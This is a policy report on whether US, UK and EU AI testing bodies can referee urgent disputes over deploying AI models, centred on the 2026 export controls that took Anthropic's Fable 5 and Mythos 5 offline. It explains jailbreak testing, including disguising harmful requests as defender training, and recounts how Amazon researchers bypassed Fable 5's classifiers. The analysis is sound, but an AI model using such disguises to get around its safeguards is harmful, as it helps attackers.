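# Can State AI Testing Bodies Act as Neutral Arbiters in Urgent Deployment Disputes?

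## What state AI testing bodies do and what a neutral arbiter would need

State AI testing bodies are government units that test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have followed, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The three bodies most involved with the leading models are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union's AI Office.

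When a government wants a model withdrawn and the developer insists that it is safe, a state testing body works for one of the parties to the dispute. It may still seem a natural referee, because outsiders cannot check the results of developers' own tests and some tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that launched the British institute, gives both reasons. The body may also have no say in the dispute. When US export controls took Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

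### The three bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed agreements that allow tests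 before and after release.

CAISI can test and advise, but it cannot issue orders. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, has the power to restrict a model through export controls.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger but has no more formal power. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and companies, and funds outside research. Its founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as safe. Companies share their models with it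 voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that forcing them to do so would take new legislation.

The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it alone of the three works under a statute with penalties. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in three steps:

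1. The Office can demand documents from a developer.
2. If the documents do not suffice, or if a panel of independent scientists raises a formal alert about a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask for access to the model, source code included, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. The Commission can request changes. Under *Article 93*, in the same European Commission edition, it may ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

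A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to avoid fines, and in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice".

Under Article 93, the Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition, only the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On that wording, even in Europe a model could be withdrawn from the market without a test result to support the decision.

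### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In a simple version, testers build an isolated copy of an office network, instruct the model to break into one machine and fetch a file, and count how often it succeeds over many attempts. Testers can use these results to compare models. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of models whose weights anyone can download and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

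In a safeguard test, testers try to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what training misses, so a model may be able to do something that an ordinary user cannot get it to do. If the model refuses to write working attack code, for example, testers might disguise the request as a training exercise for network defenders. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a wide range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned tests ranging from realistic attacks on a whole system to close examination of single safeguard components.

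One successful break-in proves that the model can carry one out, and one working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail. A failed attempt at either proves much less, because the testers may have lacked time, skill or the right software around the model. According to the British founding paper, evaluations may be unable to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to assure anyone that its safeguards work, and evaluators can underestimate what a system can do.

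In an urgent dispute, a government that says a model is dangerous may need only one good demonstration, which a small team can sometimes produce in days. No quick test can give the developer what it needs to prove the model safe, which is evidence that the danger is absent. An arbiter that reported only whether it had found a jailbreak would therefore favour withdrawal almost every time. To be fair to both sides, it would also have to report how much effort the jailbreak took, how often it worked, and whether it gave an attacker better help than another model would.

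### Facts and acceptable risk

Testing can measure what a model can do and how reliably its safeguards hold, but it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose testers report that a skilled attacker needed ten hours to get past the safeguards and then obtained useful help in one attempt out of five. A minister worried about hospital networks may want the model withdrawn, while the developer may reply that hospitals use the same model to find and fix their own security weaknesses. Both can accept the test results and still disagree about release because they weigh the harms and benefits differently. In a democracy, someone accountable to voters or legislators should make that choice.

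Britain offers an example of this division of labour. On 30 November 2026, UK AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute gave its technical judgment that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham dealt with the political question by calling for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

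The choice of what to test also affects a testing body's neutrality. In 2023 the British institute's priorities included social harms such as bias. In a 2025 letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister removed bias and freedom of speech from its agenda and directed it towards the most serious risks. Such a choice is defensible, but a testing body can report every result accurately and still give a partial picture if the government decides everything it tests.

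### Four roles

Debates about AI oversight often run together four jobs that other industries tend to keep apart. A certifier approves a product before anyone may use it. An enforcer restricts or penalises. An investigator establishes facts and need not have any power to act on them. An adjudicator hears two parties, applies a rule and gives a decision with reasons. For the most capable general-purpose models, the roles currently fall out like this:

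| Role | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | None in law | None | None (outside assessors exist only for "high-risk" AI systems) |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department, through BIS | No dedicated AI power | European Commission |
| Investigator | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Adjudicator | Courts | Courts | EU courts |

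The certifier's row has the fewest entries. The AI Act does have certifiers for "high-risk" systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that a national authority designates "notified bodies" to assess a system before it enters the market, and a different national authority checks systems afterwards. Notified bodies must be independent of the company whose product they assess. This protects them against pressure from industry, but in a deployment dispute the pressure can also come from the government. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, after a postponement that the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

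In the EU, the Commission both investigates developers of general-purpose models and enforces the rules against them. This helps its investigators get documents, because they can threaten a fine. But it also means that the Commission decides whether to act while supervising the people who establish whether there are grounds to act. The AI Act gives developers some protection through a recital that, in Springlex's unofficial edition, extends to them the procedural rights companies already have under the EU's market surveillance law. Developers can use these rights to contest a decision, but the rights do not make the Commission neutral.

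A neutral arbiter for an urgent dispute would have to investigate the facts while following the rules that bind an adjudicator. It would take technical evidence from both sides, apply the same tests to every developer and publish its reasons, with secret details removed where necessary. It would not need the power to withdraw a model. One argument against giving it that power is that companies may tell more to testers who cannot punish them. The counterargument is that a body without power is easy to ignore.

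### Independence in law and in practice

A body is legally independent if a statute protects it from the people it might displease, for example by letting ministers dismiss its head only for misconduct or by requiring it to publish its findings. None of the three bodies has this protection. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law. UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry. The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission. The Act's wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the Office "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission can therefore reorganise the Office.

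In practice, a testing body's independence depends first on money. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph considers it badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A body that cannot afford to test a model properly has to rely on the developer's own results, even if it is legally independent.

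Appointments and publication matter as much. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days and later stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Neither step required a change in the law. Access to models is the fourth lever, and for this UK AISI depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still see UK AISI as a possible honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Their argument has some force in a dispute between the US government and an American company, since Britain is not a party, but it would be stronger if the US government could not interrupt the institute's access to models.

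Another problem is that CAISI and the AI Office have duties besides testing. CAISI's mandate includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, promotes the adoption of AI as well as policing it. These duties give a party that loses a dispute a reason to doubt the test result, even if the result is correct.

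A testing body can also have more influence than its legal powers suggest. UK AISI has no statutory powers, yet Transformer judged it more influential within its government than CAISI is in Washington, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This influence is useful but fragile, and it is not the same as neutrality. A company in a dispute with the prime minister may not see one of the prime minister's advisers as impartial.

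### Three questions for each case

An evaluator's formal status is weak evidence, so it is more useful to look at what happened to evaluators under pressure, both in AI and in older fields that have faced the same problem. The cases can be compared by asking three questions about each.

*Who could overrule or replace the evaluator?* Ministers can accept a finding and decide to take the risk anyway without compromising the evaluator's neutrality, because that political judgment belongs to them. But a minister who has the finding rewritten, or replaces the person who made it, interferes with the facts and destroys that neutrality. The two can look alike from outside, particularly when nobody publishes the original finding.

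*How long did the assessment take, and what could it support?* Whether an assessment took long enough depends on the conclusion that officials or companies drew from it. Two days may be enough to confirm that a reported jailbreak works, but far too little to show that a model's safeguards will hold against skilled attackers.

The way to tell whether a testing body is independent or obedient is to look at what happened to findings that someone in power did not want. If the body has agreed with its government in every known case, its record would look the same either way. Unwelcome findings are also the hardest to observe, because a successfully suppressed finding leaves no trace, so the known cases probably make evaluators look freer than they are.

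## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide, and Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. CAISI, the obvious body to referee the dispute, was part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

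### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Anthropic added classifiers to it, which are separate AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

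Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, private firms, UK AISI and the US government spent a total of thousands of hours testing these safeguards before launch. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One partner firm sent Fable 5 harmful requests, some using publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

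UK AISI got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day but released the model anyway, reasoning that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks altogether and that a developer can only make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

The American testers' findings are not public. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the deployment. No official seems to have confirmed this, and no American law provided for such an approval. An executive order of 2 June had only set up a voluntary review. Without a published decision, outsiders cannot tell whether "approval" meant a considered judgment or only that nobody objected.

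Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and was contesting the designation in court.

A second dispute concerned access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat.

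### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, although Politico quoted a source saying the government had asked the company for feedback.

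Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes a frantic 24 hours in which senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several tense calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic also told the White House that other available models could easily do the same, according to Fortune (2026), but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

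The two sides disagree about nearly everything else in those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The company's side denies any refusal. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic describes a first call that contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official said the company had told the White House that Amodei could not come to the phone because he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

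Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models that evening.

Only about a day had passed since Jassy's warning, leaving little time to find out how far the bypass reached or whether other models would do the same.

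### From shutdown to restoration, 13 June to 1 July

Talks began at once, and the rest of the dispute ran as follows:

- 13 June: Lutnick and Cairncross spoke for the government in calls with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026).
- 14 June: More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions.
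- 15 June: Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- 18 June: Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order.
- 23 June: An Anthropic customer sued the government.
- 26 June: Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations.
- 30 June: Commerce withdrew all the controls.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public.

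Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations were approved to use it, including major companies and government agencies. Amazon's report concerned the classifiers around Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with. Its main protection was control over who could use it, and Lutnick's list gave the government that control. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was not clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

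Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the classifier a success rate of over 99 percent against the reported technique, but does not give the number of attempts. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

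Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which of these steps had persuaded officials. Anthropic blocked the bypass while maintaining that it was harmless, and Commerce lifted the controls without publishing any evidence that the bypass had been dangerous. The settlement is therefore very weak evidence of who was right on 12 June.

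### How an is-informed letter works

In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a named item needs an export license from then on. Export controls usually rest on published rules, which a company can read to find out whether its product needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It does not publish the letters, and they often precede a public rule.

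The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July. This makes the procedure attractive in an emergency. The letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

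Letters of this kind usually name particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every country and every "foreign person" wherever located, including those living in the United States. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that an export can therefore take place while the model and the user are both inside the United States. Anthropic needed a license to give even its own foreign employees access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut out everyone, including Americans.

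Commerce's power to do this is doubtful. Customers of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have given BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority. The firm thought that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave the government's finding of a military intelligence risk a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using such a finding to impose a worldwide license requirement.

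### The limits on appeal

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a license. The application would have gone to the department that had just imposed the restriction.

The courts offered less recourse than they do against most federal decisions. A company harmed by an agency's order can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. But under section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review does not apply to export control functions, with narrow exceptions, and neither do its rules on public notice, comment and formal hearings.

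A challenger can still argue that an agency has exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, made the first argument. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit.

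An argument of this kind is about what a statute covers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Amazon's bypass was dangerous, and a court could accept or reject the argument without hearing any evidence on that question.

### The government's case

Officials had good reasons to take a report about Fable 5 more seriously than the same report about another model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world, and it had kept the previous Mythos model from general release because of the risk. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters, so a gap in the filters might give any customer some of those capabilities. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level.

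Officials also believed the gap was wide. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the order stemmed partly from a belief that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That belief would fit the legal ground about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. But the report did not make clear what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

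Much of the officials' case concerned Anthropic's conduct. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" and of lost trust, and officials in the White House, Treasury and Commerce felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. No testing body could have settled that part of the dispute, and if the company's attitude was the real reason for the order, good test results would not have been enough to lift it.

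### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first objection was to the evidence. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had, however, seen a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

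By 30 June Anthropic had run a fuller comparison and found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on this task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

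Some outside experts agreed that the research did not show dangerous new capabilities. One of them, the security specialist Katie Moussouris, had read third-party research on ways around Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic gave her the copy.

If eight weaker models can produce the same code, an attacker gains nothing from getting it out of Fable 5. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The officials claimed that the same technique could unlock the rest of the model's abilities, and weaker models' performance on easy tasks cannot refute that. An evaluator could have tested the claim directly by applying the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, and counting the successes. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither it nor the government published results from such a test.

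A simpler factual question also stayed open: whether the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were previously known. Anthropic said they were, but according to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the model had found previously unknown ones. Anyone with Amazon's report could have checked each flaw against public records, probably within a day.

Anthropic's public statements were also slightly more favourable to the company during the crisis than before or after it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had mentioned UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but on 12 June it said only that no tester had found one. It mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account but not in the 12 June statement. These omissions do not make the company's main argument wrong, but they are a reason to want someone else to report the results.

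The earlier conflict with the Pentagon gave observers another reason to doubt the government. Just Security noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models, and that some people suspected it of targeting the company. Sacks denied any connection. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). The available evidence cannot establish the officials' motives, but a published technical finding would at least have let others judge whether the order was justified regardless of them.

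### CAISI's part in the decision

Officials have pointed to three different bodies when asked who assessed the risk.

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026), and he credited "our evaluation of the risks". When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessments. His testimony does not establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before the letter went out, or that it had recommended the controls.

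When Secretary Lutnick announced the end of the controls on 30 June, he cited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks" and did not mention CAISI, although the head of BIS had referred a question about analysis to CAISI. The two statements may be compatible, since CAISI could measure what a model can do while BIS judges who might get hold of it, but the two officials still pointed to different bodies for the analysis.

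According to We Got This Covered's account of Politico's reporting, a senior White House official gave a third answer, saying that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, which the government then regarded as "proof". The agency is part of the Defense Department, with which Anthropic was already in litigation. It has deep expertise in this field, and its confirmation would be serious evidence that the bypass worked. Without a published finding, the public can't tell whether the agency also confirmed the larger claim about the model's full abilities.

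Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved". The center seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But he was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first discussions, who were Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross, Kessler and three White House aides. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the order. By then the government had decided that the model was too dangerous, and the remaining task was to find terms for its return.

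Even on those terms, others seem to have had more influence. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* lists Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles among the people running AI policy. It mentions Fall only as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad.

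The public knows what CAISI concluded only through Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have commented. It probably could not have published a report, because the administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments that month.

If Anthropic's sentence is accurate, its most important detail is the mention of the old safeguards, which were in place when Lutnick ordered the restrictions on 12 June. It would mean that the department's own testers thought highly of protections their Secretary had treated as inadequate. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the verdict favourably, but it also had a strong reason not to misquote a department that could bring back the controls, so it is unlikely to have invented the verdict outright.

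The sentence is still poor evidence on the disputed point. It gives no method, numbers or date for the tests, so it is unclear whether CAISI rated the old safeguards before the order or during the talks. Safeguards can also be extraordinarily strong by industry standards and still have one serious gap.

CAISI and BIS both answer to Lutnick, who signed the order, took part in the negotiations and decided when they had succeeded. If CAISI's researchers had concluded on 12 June that the bypass was trivial, they would have had to tell Lutnick, who was about to act on the opposite view, and they had no right to tell anyone else. The only CAISI finding that reached the public was one that nobody in power had a reason to suppress. By 30 June a favourable verdict suited both sides, because Anthropic wanted its model back on sale and Lutnick wanted to announce that his department had made it safe.

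### What Congress asked

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the reasoning behind the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their 12 questions, which make a fair list of what a government should disclose when it takes a product off the market. The members requested a response by 26 June and offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, though some answers came out in other ways.

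| Questions (numbers as in the letter) | What became public by mid-July |
|---|---|
| 1. Which legal powers did Commerce use? | Two powers, known from press and legal accounts of the order |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that none was required |
| 3. What facts supported the finding of a military intelligence risk? | No official evidence |
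| 4. Which technical evaluations did it rely on, and who took part? | No report; officials named CAISI, BIS and the National Security Agency |
| 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them to the same standard? | Anthropic's own comparison, and one unnamed official's assertion that other models fall below the threshold |
| 6 and 7. When did the government first raise its concerns, did it ask for a voluntary fix, and did it share its evidence? | Both sides describe a request to pull the model; they dispute how much time and detail Anthropic received |
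| 8 to 10. What criteria and timetable would apply to lifting the controls, restoring access or granting a license? | None |
| 11. Who decides whether access can return? | Lutnick, judging by his letters |
| 12. Will other developers receive such letters, or will there be a general rule? | No commitment; Kessler said he expected more rules |

Kessler's reply to the second question is incomplete. The House members had asked on what authority Commerce could skip the process that Congress set for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler explained that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that license applications do, but that sign-off is separate from the process they had asked about.

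The fourth and fifth questions were the ones a testing body could have answered. A short report from CAISI could have covered both without describing the technique. It would have given Anthropic definite findings to contest and Commerce a better defense than anonymous briefings.

Because the criteria were missing, Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing what result would satisfy the government. They were still missing when the dispute ended. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic had committed to work diligently with the government on protocols for present and future models and to report malicious activity. Neither commitment comes with a published measure of how well the safeguards must perform.

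## The voluntary US review before release and the delay of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release. The order was meant to catch problems like those behind the restrictions before release, when a developer can fix them without cutting off any customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model that the government held back before launch, although the review was still being designed.

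### The order, step by step

The review concerns only one kind of danger, a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a procedure with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring a model's cyber skills. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
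2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

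The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month.

CAISI does not appear in the order, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body. The NSA's parent department was in litigation with Anthropic, so Anthropic, at least, had reason to doubt the neutrality of the official who would classify its models.

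The order contains no instructions for what to do when a dispute begins. If reviewers find something alarming on day 20, nobody has to make a decision, give reasons or meet a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, and the review might be too short to identify the risks.

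Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it only stops agencies from using the review as the legal basis for a license. Another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, including export controls, which is how Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models without breaching the order.

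### Why the window shrank to 30 days

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing in that draft as mandatory. Trump called off the signing in May. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that he feared the order would get "in the way" of America's lead over China and other competitors.

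The AI adviser David Sacks secured the shorter, 30-day window and the voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one, a source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pressed for the clause on licensing.

None of these accounts mentions how long a sound evaluation takes. The 30-day limit seems to have come from a negotiation about competitiveness, so it is poor evidence that 30 days are enough. The White House was reluctant to call the process oversight. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it denied conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

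### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model ready before officials had finished designing the review. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had, in Axios' words, "tested and approved" it.

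The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It became public on 25 June. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

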